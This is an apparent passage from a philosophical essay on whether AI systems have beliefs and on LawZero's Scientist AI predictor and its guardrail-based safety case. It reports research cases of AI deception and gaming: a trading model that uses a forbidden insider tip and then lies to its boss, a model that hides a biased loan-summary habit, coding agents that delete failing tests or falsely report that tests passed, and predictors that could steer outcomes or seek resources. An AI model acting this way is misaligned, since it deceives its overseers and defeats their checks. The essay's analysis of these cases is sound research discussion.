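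Broersen's argument about what such training can achieve is conceptual and doesn't rest on measurements of how often a chatbot's answers and behaviour diverge, so the experiments on probabilities and decisions don't refute it directly. A chatbot's answers and decisions might agree because both follow patterns in human writing, without either depending on the other. But people's statements don't usually cause their other actions either. A man who says that the ice is thin and walks round the lake does both because he believes that it is thin. A chatbot would be similar in this respect if something in the network influenced both its answers and its decisions. Mendozza and Søgaard found some evidence of this: altering the activations that mark statements as true changes a model's behaviour.

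Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever reach the opposite conclusion much more directly. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, they argue that language models have beliefs and desires because the models can answer questions and make suggestions. This argument has the advantage of starting from something everyone can observe. But "answering" could mean either producing a correct and relevant sentence or telling someone what one takes to be true. In the first sense, Williams's airport machine and the man in Searle's room also answer questions. In the second sense, anything that answers has beliefs, but a sceptic will deny that chatbots answer in that sense. Cappelen and Dever could reply that chatbots differ from these cases because they can answer an enormous range of questions, but then the breadth and coherence of the answers would support their conclusion, rather than the mere ability to answer.

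In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, Schwitzgebel treats belief as almost entirely a matter of this sort of coherence. He thinks that a belief, like a hot temper, is a pattern of dispositions, and that the sort of brain or program behind them makes no difference. But some of them are dispositions to have conscious experiences, so he thinks a system without experience could be at most a borderline believer. To avoid having to settle whether machines are conscious, he introduces the term *belief\**, which requires only the right patterns of behaviour and of inner states that we can define through behaviour.

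A language model has the belief\* that Paris is the capital of France if it reliably gives that answer when asked, uses it where relevant, rarely denies it or claims not to know, draws the obvious conclusions from it, and keeps to it unless new evidence appears. Schwitzgebel thought that the models of early 2025 met these conditions for common knowledge but not in general. In March 2025 he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, listed the elements in order, and then concluded, correctly, that the answer was cobalt. His conditions still apply to the newer models that have replaced it, and are close to what Smolin and Wilder measured for degrees of belief.

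Schwitzgebel expects people to drop the asterisk, especially when they talk about robots. He imagines a nursing robot that has left a patient's pills in a drawer. Someone moves them, and when the pills are due, the robot rolls to the drawer and finds it empty. We would naturally say it went there because it believed the pills were still in the drawer. The robot's mistake leads to a failed errand, much as the one-year-old's mistake about her toy leads her to the wrong box, while a text-only model's mistake can lead only to more text. Schwitzgebel says that such a model could never believe anything if belief requires dispositions to bodily action, but that it might if dispositions to use language are enough.

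The philosopher David Chalmers has similarly proposed the term "quasi-beliefs". A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as though it had the corresponding belief, whether or not it really believes anything. Both terms help people predict what a machine will do, but they leave open whether the machine is itself mistaken when it gets something wrong, which is the difference between the calculator and the shopkeeper.

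Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, asks when it is appropriate to use the word "belief" without qualification, and disclaims any theory of what belief really is. He says the word's original use is in making sense of creatures that find things out and adjust what they do and say. For example, a person asked whether a pot is full of water can walk over, look inside and report back, but a simple chatbot cannot. Shanahan thinks it is misleading to speak of the beliefs of a bare network that only assigns probabilities to words, but natural to speak loosely of what a chatbot thinks. In his view, the need for caution lessens as engineers add cameras, then the ability to fetch web pages or run programs, and finally a real or simulated body.

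Some of these additions let a system check its statements against the world, and others let it act. Shanahan's example includes both because people learn about pots by moving, but a machine could have one without the other. A camera pointed at the pot would let a system check whether it was full even if the system could never move, while legs without any sensor would let it walk to the pot but learn nothing. If the need for caution lessens mainly because a system can check its statements, then his examples support evidence more than agency as a requirement for belief. An instrument that could record but not act might then come quite close to having beliefs in the ordinary sense of the word.

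### Systems that run programs

Many systems built from language models now do more than converse. A developer may ask one to repair software, and it reads the files, writes a plan, edits the code, runs tests and tries something else if a test fails. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that Claude Mythos Preview succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements beyond that length unreliable.

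Such a system can make both the shopper's mistake and the detective's. If its edit breaks the software, the code needs changing. If it reports that every test passed when one failed, the report needs correcting. We can also compare what the system says with what it does. If it reports that a file doesn't exist and then opens that file, we have reason to doubt the report. Smith and colleagues suggest that more active systems may be better subjects for research on deception for this reason.

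But a chatbot's actions can be ambiguous too. In an experiment by Scheurer and colleagues, a model plays a trading program called Alpha and receives a tip that company policy forbids it to use. If it makes the trade, its boss asks whether it had inside information, and the model may deny that it did. Smith and colleagues point out that the instructions gave the model an elaborate role, and it may have treated both the trade and the denial as part of the story, even though they look like a clear case of acting on a belief and then lying about it.

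A deed can also be a habit produced by training, with no plan behind it. In another experiment they discuss, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring applicants of some nationalities but penalised it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe the other applicants more critically. It may have been concealing its reasons, or it may just have picked up a habit of writing harsher summaries for certain people. Smith and colleagues compare this problem to that of interpreting a dog that whines at the door as if it needed to relieve itself, then plays in the garden. If it keeps whining the same way at an owner who is plainly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens the door. Similarly, researchers can change what a model has reason to believe about its audience and see whether its behaviour adapts.

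These systems plainly do things, so the dispute is mostly about whether they do them for stable goals of their own. Goldstein and Levinstein find it natural to say that a coding system believes certain things about the code, wants to satisfy the user and intends to follow its plan. They hesitate for three reasons. First, the user sets the goal. Second, each session usually starts without any memory of the last, so no lasting set of beliefs builds up. Third, the system's behavior depends on its initial training, its further training, and instructions from its developer and user, all of which may conflict. Raphaël Millière, whom they cite, argues that current methods of further training create shallow tendencies that vary with the prompt, rather than a real capacity to weigh one value against another.

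The origin of the goal seems the weakest of these reasons. A carpenter who builds a staircase to a customer's design gets his goal from someone else, and he can still fail at it. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) makes a related point about responsibility, that no judge requires people to have controlled everything that formed their characters. On his account, a system acts freely if we have good reason to explain its behaviour by its beliefs and goals, it has alternatives to choose from, and those beliefs and goals make the difference to what it does. None of these conditions requires a system to have invented its own goals, though List does not claim that current AI systems meet them.

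The carpenter still differs from the coding system. He took the job for reasons of his own, such as needing the money, and he could refuse to build a staircase that would collapse. If a system would pursue any goal in its instructions equally readily, then a failed repair is a failure by the user's standard, and it is unclear whether anything has gone badly for the system. Developers do train models to refuse some requests, which might give the models something like standards of their own. But Smith and colleagues note that models vary widely in whether they reason about a request before refusing it or merely react to certain features of it.

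Lack of memory is also a weak objection. Someone with severe amnesia may believe, for the length of a conversation, that her visitor is a doctor, and act on that belief by describing her symptoms. The conflict between different sources of goals is a more serious objection, because it can make the system's behavior hard to explain even within a single task. Suppose a coding system deletes a failing test when the user wanted working software. We could say that it wanted the tests to pass and believed that deleting one would achieve this, or that it wanted to repair the software and wrongly believed that the test was faulty. To choose between these explanations, we would have to see what it did in other cases, such as when it had clear evidence that the test was sound.

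Smolin and Wilder examined this sort of consistency for degrees of belief in single decisions and left longer tasks to future work. They specified what counted as success in many of the decisions, so their results provide more evidence about the stability of the models' information than about that of any goals. The results suggest that a system's estimates can stay much the same while the goals it serves change from one prompt to the next. Someone who thinks that only agents have beliefs must therefore say whether it is enough for a system to pursue goals that other people give it.

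## Scientist AI: a system designed to predict and to want nothing

LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wants to build an AI system that pursues no goals, unlike the systems most developers are building. Bengio and several colleagues proposed it in February 2025, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, under the name Scientist AI. It would estimate how likely claims are to be true and have no preference about what happens as a result. If such a system worked and had beliefs, those beliefs could be true or false, but the system could not act well or badly.

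LawZero's reasons concern safety. Bengio thinks each stage of a language model's training can give it goals nobody chose. In the first stage, it may copy the aims of the people whose writing it learns from, and in the second, it may learn to say whatever wins approval. In *Introducing LawZero*, he proposes training an AI to be more like a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without acting like one.

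### Understanding without preference

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), LawZero's overview of the project, argues that there can be understanding without preference, because a simulator of the laws of nature would predict an apple's fall without preferring any outcome, whoever was asleep under the tree. The comparison shows that something can produce predictions without wanting anything, as a thermometer already does on a small scale. It does not show whether the simulator would understand what it predicted.

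Fornasiere and colleagues divide agency into three parts, each a matter of degree:

- Affordances are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display weights, whereas a language model with internet access can send emails and run programs.
- Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer some outcomes and to favour behaviour that leads to them. A chess engine prefers winning to losing.
- Intelligence is the ability to learn, remember and reason from what one knows.

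LawZero wants Scientist AI to have a great deal of intelligence, few affordances and as little goal-directedness as possible. Fornasiere and colleagues count even slight biases as preferences. A program that learns to label photographs by matching its probabilities to the correct labels has no goal in their sense, but it gains one if its developers give one kind of photograph double weight. By that standard, a smoke alarm has a preference if its makers set it to err towards false alarms.

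Scientist AI would have two main components. A generator proposes hypotheses, explanations and lines of reasoning, and an estimator assesses how probable they are. The system relies on the estimator's assessments, so it can tolerate misleading arguments from the generator, much as a mathematician can check a proof without trusting its author. LawZero's later safety case calls these components the Explainer and the Predictor. If the system were asked about an unproven theorem, the Explainer might suggest several proof sketches. The Predictor would assign probabilities to the statements in each sketch, and the system would average the results.

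Before training, LawZero would also rewrite the data, a step it calls contextualization. Only direct measurements, program outputs and proven theorems would appear as plain facts. Nearly everything else would become a record of who said what, where and when. For example, "The Sun revolves around the Earth" would become a statement that Ptolemy wrote this, which is true even though his claim is false. If the internet filled up with claims that the Earth is flat, an ordinary language model would become more likely to repeat them, whereas the Predictor should only learn more about the people who make them.

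The system treats the truth of each claim as a latent variable, something it has to infer because nobody observed it directly. Whenever the data record that an author wrote X, the Explainer must include "X is true" among the possible explanations, so the Predictor has to keep estimating whether what people say is true. Users would phrase their questions as plain factual statements. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the input is "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the output is a probability of 0.05.

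### What the safety case proves and assumes

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out the safety case in July 2026. They would train the Predictor to approximate the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would reach from a fixed dataset. This reasoner starts with a probability for every possible causal account of the world, favouring the simpler ones, and then adjusts the probabilities according to how well each account explains the data. If P₀ stands for the starting probabilities and D for the dataset, the target for a statement *y* in a context *x* is

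P(*y* | *x*) = P₀(*y* | *x*, D)

The target can be wrong if the data are misleading. Bengio and colleagues still call it honest because it depends only on the starting probabilities and the data, not on what would happen if someone heard the answer.

The training must also be consequence-invariant, meaning it never favours a Predictor because of the effects of its answers. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who wants to forecast Brazil's World Cup results correctly. If he plays for Brazil, he can predict a defeat and then lose on purpose. A Predictor might learn a similar trick if its training rewarded forecasts for coming true after people had read them. LawZero would therefore train each version on a fixed set of past records. Later events could go into a larger dataset for a new round of training.

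Bengio and colleagues make this precise by imagining that someone swaps futures that were equally probable beforehand. One of their examples involves a counter that moves left or right along a line, and whose next step depends partly on the published forecast. Let *b*(*z*) be the amount by which the forecast probability of a step to the right, from position *z*, differs from one half. If the set-up is the same when we exchange left and right, a Predictor that favours neither direction must satisfy

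*b*(−*z*) = −*b*(*z*)

A Predictor that steered the counter towards 5 would break this rule, because it would have to lean the same way at 2 and at −2. But one that steered it towards 0 would satisfy the rule, so the rule does not exclude every goal. Bengio and colleagues prove that the ideal target satisfies it. They require the training process to satisfy it too, but not every Predictor produced during training, since a partly trained one may make errors that break the rule.

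The main theorem concerns a Predictor behind a guardrail. The designers first specify a harmful event, such as the system copying itself to an outside computer. Before releasing an answer, a surrounding program asks the Predictor how much the release would raise the risk of that event compared with saying nothing, and it withholds the answer if the increase is too large. A Predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it behind this guardrail would still raise the risk by more than a set amount. Bengio and colleagues then sort all possible Predictors into bands according to how far they are from the target, and define two numbers:

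- R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training.
- C is the most by which training can multiply that share within a band.

The probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is then at most C × R, because the dangerous share of each band after training is at most C × R and the average over all the bands can't exceed that. If at most one Predictor in a billion were dangerous and training raised the share at most a thousandfold, the probability would be at most one in a million.

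The theorem does not show that either number is small. Bengio and colleagues argue that both should be, but they acknowledge that nobody can calculate them directly and that tests could refute a low estimate of R but not certify one. They also have to assume that the ideal target would be safe enough behind the guardrail. The argument does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, or agents that developers build around the Predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes it as a formal case that rests on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee".

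For now, the question of what Scientist AI would believe is about a design. The safety case reports no experiments, and it states what contextualization must achieve without giving a finished method. It suggests some tests, such as training an existing language model further on contextualized data and comparing the result with ordinary models. In the March overview, Fornasiere and colleagues describe the work as under way, with tests of each component at increasing scales.

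### Whether the Predictor would believe its predictions

LawZero often describes the Predictor as though it would have beliefs. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* summarizes a talk by Bengio (2025) as saying that the factual form of question will reveal what the AI "actually believes". His phrase in the talk itself was "what the AI really thinks". In LawZero's July statement, he said that the system would report its beliefs honestly. In the ordinary sense, being honest means saying what you believe, so only something with beliefs can be honest. But in the safety case, "honest" means calibrated, fair and non-strategic, and a good thermometer can be honest in much the same way without believing anything.

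The Predictor would closely resemble Williams's airport machine. It could output only its estimate, and it couldn't choose to withhold it, because the surrounding program decides that. Williams thought that a believer must be able to mislead, whereas LawZero is trying to build a system that doesn't. He would presumably have said that the Predictor could know when a flight leaves but couldn't believe it. This fits another of Bengio's descriptions, in BGR's *LawZero Will Be An 'Honest' AI That Protects You From Rogue Agents*, of machines without selves or goals that are "just pure knowledge machines". But the ability to lie still seems the wrong requirement for belief, for the same reasons as with the airport machine.

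LawZero wants the Predictor to care about nothing, which is what Haugeland criticised in computers when he said they don't give a damn. On the argument from answerability, the Predictor would therefore have no beliefs. Training that favours accuracy need not make the Predictor care about accuracy, just as evolution favours genetic fitness without making animals care about it, although LawZero's phrase "disinterest in anything other than accuracy" suggests that the Predictor would. The weaker requirement, that a believer have something to lose by being wrong, would also exclude the Predictor, because LawZero means to give it no stake in anything.

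The Predictor does better on Dennett's theory, for the same reasons as the elaborate thermometer that discounts readings from its own sensor, and it would have far more knowledge than the thermometer. Dennett's rule was to attribute to a system beliefs in the truths relevant to its interests. The Predictor has no interests, but each user's question would determine which truths were relevant.

Contextualization would also put the Predictor in a position like that of Davidson's interpreter, because it would have to work out from what people say both what they believe and what is true. To explain Ptolemy's writings, it must represent him as having been wrong, which suggests some grasp of false belief. But Davidson's man with the empty pocket recognised his own mistake. The Predictor keeps no record of its previous answers, so it could not be surprised to find it had been wrong, though a user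 could show it an old answer and ask how likely that answer was to be true.

Teleosemanticists would ask what uses the Predictor's states. A training procedure that only compares an output with a target does not yet use that output in their sense. But within Scientist AI, the system would use some estimates to make others. Suppose twenty chemists have written that a compound is poisonous. The estimate that it is poisonous helps the system predict what they wrote, and training adjusts that estimate if the predictions go wrong. The inner estimate therefore has a consumer and a history of selection, as the representation of the board does in Othello-GPT. Nothing further in the Predictor uses the final output, and it has no effect on the world until the guardrail or a user acts on it.

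It is harder to say when such an estimate would be false. Suppose all the evidence suggests that a drug works, but it doesn't. A Predictor that gives a probability of 0.95 that the drug works has matched its training target perfectly, yet it is badly wrong about the drug. A teleosemanticist could reply that such estimates normally help to predict medical records because they reflect whether drugs work, so the estimate is about the drug and not the records. Bengio and colleagues similarly assume that facts will usually provide the best explanations, since one fact can account for what many people said in different places.

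If that assumption failed, the system might use "X is true" to mean that respected people accept X. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* raised the same worry about ordinary language models. Bengio admitted in his talk that he couldn't completely rule out this change in meaning, but he thought it shouldn't happen and that researchers could test for it.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can be certain to produce an AI that honestly reports its best guess. In the paper's example, an AI answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rain and wind. Its developers can check its answers about those measurements, but they have no record of sunshine. One AI might report its best guess about the sunshine, while another might give whatever answer people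 would judge to be true. If people's judgments were always right during training, both AIs would receive the same rewards. The paper says that this result also applies to systems that are not agents, including Scientist AI.

This does not contradict the safety theorem, which concerns the probability of harm and doesn't guarantee honesty. Francis Rhys Ward worked on both papers. Bengio and colleagues accept that their design only partly solves the problem. The Explainer must state its reasons in ordinary language, and those reasons have to help the system predict its data, so reasons given only for show should make its predictions less accurate. They concede that the network might still contain information that the stated reasons leave out.

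If it did, the best candidates for beliefs would be its inner estimates, not its printed probabilities, and researchers might look for them with truth probes. The inner estimates could then differ from the outputs, as a liar's beliefs differ from what he says. That would give the Predictor something Williams thought a believer needs, although it still couldn't choose to mislead anyone.

On theories that tie credence to preference, the Predictor has a weaker claim to credences than the monk with no preferences, because humans usually have preferences and systems of the Predictor's kind do not. The guardrail partly makes up for this by combining the Predictor's estimates with limits set by the designers. If a method has a 55 per cent chance of working, for example, it may be safe to release if it is a recipe but not if it is a way to make poison. The engineers don't have to decide separately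 how to connect each estimate with a goal, because each one is a probability attached to an English sentence. But this depends on the sentence's public meaning, just as a calculator's display depends on the public meaning of numerals. If only conscious beings can have beliefs, nothing in the design bears on whether the Predictor has any.

### Learning about causes without acting

One could object that a system that never acts can't know much about the world in the first place. When the needle of a barometer falls, a storm often follows, but pushing the needle down with a finger does not bring one. Writers on causation distinguish the two cases with the notation do( ):

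P(storm | needle low) is high, but P(storm | do(needle low)) is no higher than usual.

Someone who only watched barometers would learn that a falling reading predicts a storm, but might not learn that moving the needle doesn't cause one. A child who played with a barometer would soon discover this. Scientist AI would also need to know the effects of actions, because the guardrail depends on predicting what would happen if the system released an answer. Fornasiere and colleagues say that predicting such effects accurately remains an open problem.

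However, observation alone can reveal some causes. A car may fail to start because its battery is flat or because its tank is empty. If these faults are unrelated among cars in general, then among cars that won't start, those with plenty of fuel are more likely to have a flat battery. Two things that are unrelated overall but related among cases with the same result are typically causes of that result. Anyone with enough records can find this pattern without touching a car, provided it isn't due to coincidence or to how the records were chosen.

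Other patterns are ambiguous. If A and C tend to occur together, but have no connection once we take B into account, then B may be a common cause of both, or the middle of a chain that runs from A to C or from C to A. We can't tell which from observing these three things unless we know something more, such as their order in time. Bengio and colleagues mention a related case, in which no data could show whether an object's mass in kilograms causes its mass in pounds or the reverse.

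A system can also learn from other people's interventions. A doctor who reads the report of a randomised trial learns that a drug works without having given it to anyone, because somebody else assigned the treatment at random. LawZero intends to include the results of experiments and medical studies in the data. In *Passive Learning of Active Causal Strategies in Agents and Language Models* (2023), Andrew Lampinen and colleagues trained systems only to imitate an expert who experimented before pursuing a goal. The systems could later discover causal connections that had never appeared in their training, but only if they could carry out experiments themselves.

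These results suggest that the objection holds for some knowledge but not in general. Some causal questions could not be answered from the data if nobody had intervened, but the believer need not be the one who intervenes. When two theories fit all the past data equally well, Scientist AI would average their predictions rather than seek an experiment to decide between them. That would limit what it could find out, but historians cannot rerun a war either, and they still have beliefs about what caused it.

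Inquiry also involves choosing what to look at, because no inquirer can examine everything. In Scientist AI, the Explainer selects a few hypotheses from endlessly many, and the surrounding program may search databases or run calculations. Bengio and colleagues would allow a learned component to choose such tools only if its training rewarded better predictions and not effects on the world. So the system as a whole may have a slight sort of agency, which it can exercise well or badly in trying to answer questions correctly. On Hieronymi's account, settling a question is already an exercise of agency. The objection from inquiry therefore has some force, but it shows at most that the system is an agent whose only end is truth, not that it wants the world to be different.

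Recent theorems connect action with knowledge of causes more directly. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent that keeps doing well under a wide range of changes in its surroundings must have learned an approximate causal model of those surroundings. Their proof recovers the model from the agent's choices. As circumstances vary, the agent switches from one option to another, and the point at which it switches reveals the relevant probabilities, much as the value Sally puts on a ticket reveals her credence in rain. In *General Agents Contain World Models* (2025), Richens and colleagues proved a similar result for agents that can achieve many different multi-step goals.

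These theorems imply that sufficiently capable agents have models of the world, but not that everything with such a model is an agent. The proofs even show how to write down an agent's knowledge separately from its goals. But the resulting table of probabilities would by itself have no more beliefs than a printed timetable does, so the theorems also don't show that a model without an agent has beliefs.

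### Whether a predictor could acquire goals

Many researchers worry that a strong enough predictor would not remain disinterested. More computing power, more data and freedom from interruption would help with almost any aim, including accurate prediction, so a system that pursued accuracy might come to seek them. LawZero answers that the Predictor would not pursue accuracy in this sense, because training would adjust it to fit past records and would never reward it for making itself more accurate in future, for instance by persuading its engineers to buy more computers.

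A network might also develop goals by accident. To predict what a planner will do, it may have to work out good plans, and the planning machinery might begin to shape its own answers. Bengio and colleagues reply that representing a malicious agent is different from being one. They also argue that a Predictor with a harmful goal would have to be wrong in a coordinated way on a great many questions. Bengio compares this happening by chance to winning at Go with random moves. If only one move in a hundred is good and a game takes a hundred moves, random play wins with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰.

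The safety case has a similar example about a chatbot that gradually harms the mental health of 100 people. For this to happen, the Predictor would have to wrongly pass 100 crucial replies to each person as safe, making 10,000 errors in all. If one Predictor in a hundred made each error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues say that the figure is only illustrative and that their theorem doesn't assume independence. This matters because a hidden aim would be a single cause of all 10,000 errors, so they wouldn't be independent.

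The rarity of harmful goals among untrained networks is also weak evidence by itself that training won't produce them. Hardly any random network predicts legal moves in Othello, yet training reliably produced one that did, because every correction pushed the network in that direction. LawZero's safety case therefore depends mainly on its claim that nothing in the training pushes towards harmful goals. Consequence-invariance removes the most obvious source of such pressure, but the abilities a network needs for predicting planners could still make it more likely to have goals of its own. LawZero treats that connection as accidental and assumes it is weak. The assumption is reasonable, but only experiments could give much confidence in it.

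LawZero intends to connect the Predictor to action in some way, and its July statement names agentic extensions as a direction of current research. Bengio and colleagues describe an arrangement in which an untrusted agent would propose actions and the Predictor would estimate the harm they might cause. The combined system could be an agent even though the Predictor was not. The researchers leave the safety of such systems to future work, and note that their argument would no longer apply if developers trained the Predictor itself on the results of its actions.

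The view that belief requires present agency faces a difficulty. Suppose engineers connect the Predictor to an agent on Monday and disconnect it on Tuesday, without changing the network. It would be strange if the Predictor had beliefs only on Monday. A defender of the view could say that Monday's beliefs belong to the combined system, just as a person has beliefs and her visual cortex does not. That is a good reply, but it leaves open what the Predictor is like on Tuesday. It might be like a piece of brain on a laboratory bench, or like a patient who can no longer move. It seems closer to the patient in one respect, since it could still answer questions, weigh evidence and draw conclusions.

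### What could be owed to a believer without desires

If the Predictor did have beliefs, could people wrong it by deceiving it or switching it off? That depends largely on what makes a life go well or badly for the one who lives it. On desire theories, welfare consists in getting what one wants, so nothing could be good or bad for a being that wanted nothing. On hedonist theories, welfare consists in pleasure and the absence of suffering. A lack of desires doesn't settle whether a being can suffer, but suffering usually involves wanting it to stop, and LawZero's design gives no reason to expect the Predictor to have either the suffering or the desire.

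In *Reality+* (2022), the philosopher David Chalmers imagined conscious beings called Vulcans, who feel no pleasure or pain. He thought it would plainly be wrong to kill one for a trivial convenience. But his Vulcans have goals, such as advancing science, so a desire theorist can agree with him because death would prevent them from achieving those goals. The example shows that suffering may not be all that matters morally, but it doesn't show that we owe anything to a being with neither feelings nor goals. Those who base respect on a being's capacity to choose its own goals would also find nothing to respect in the Predictor.

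According to objective list theories, some things are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them, and knowledge is often on the list. If knowledge were good for any believer, the Predictor might be doing extremely well. Filling its dataset with falsehoods would then harm it, and retraining it on better data would benefit it. Many philosophers would object that something can be good for someone only if it can matter to her. Peter Railton defended a requirement of this sort in 1986, arguing that a person's good should not be something to which she is entirely indifferent. If a system wanted nothing, its knowledge would not meet that requirement.
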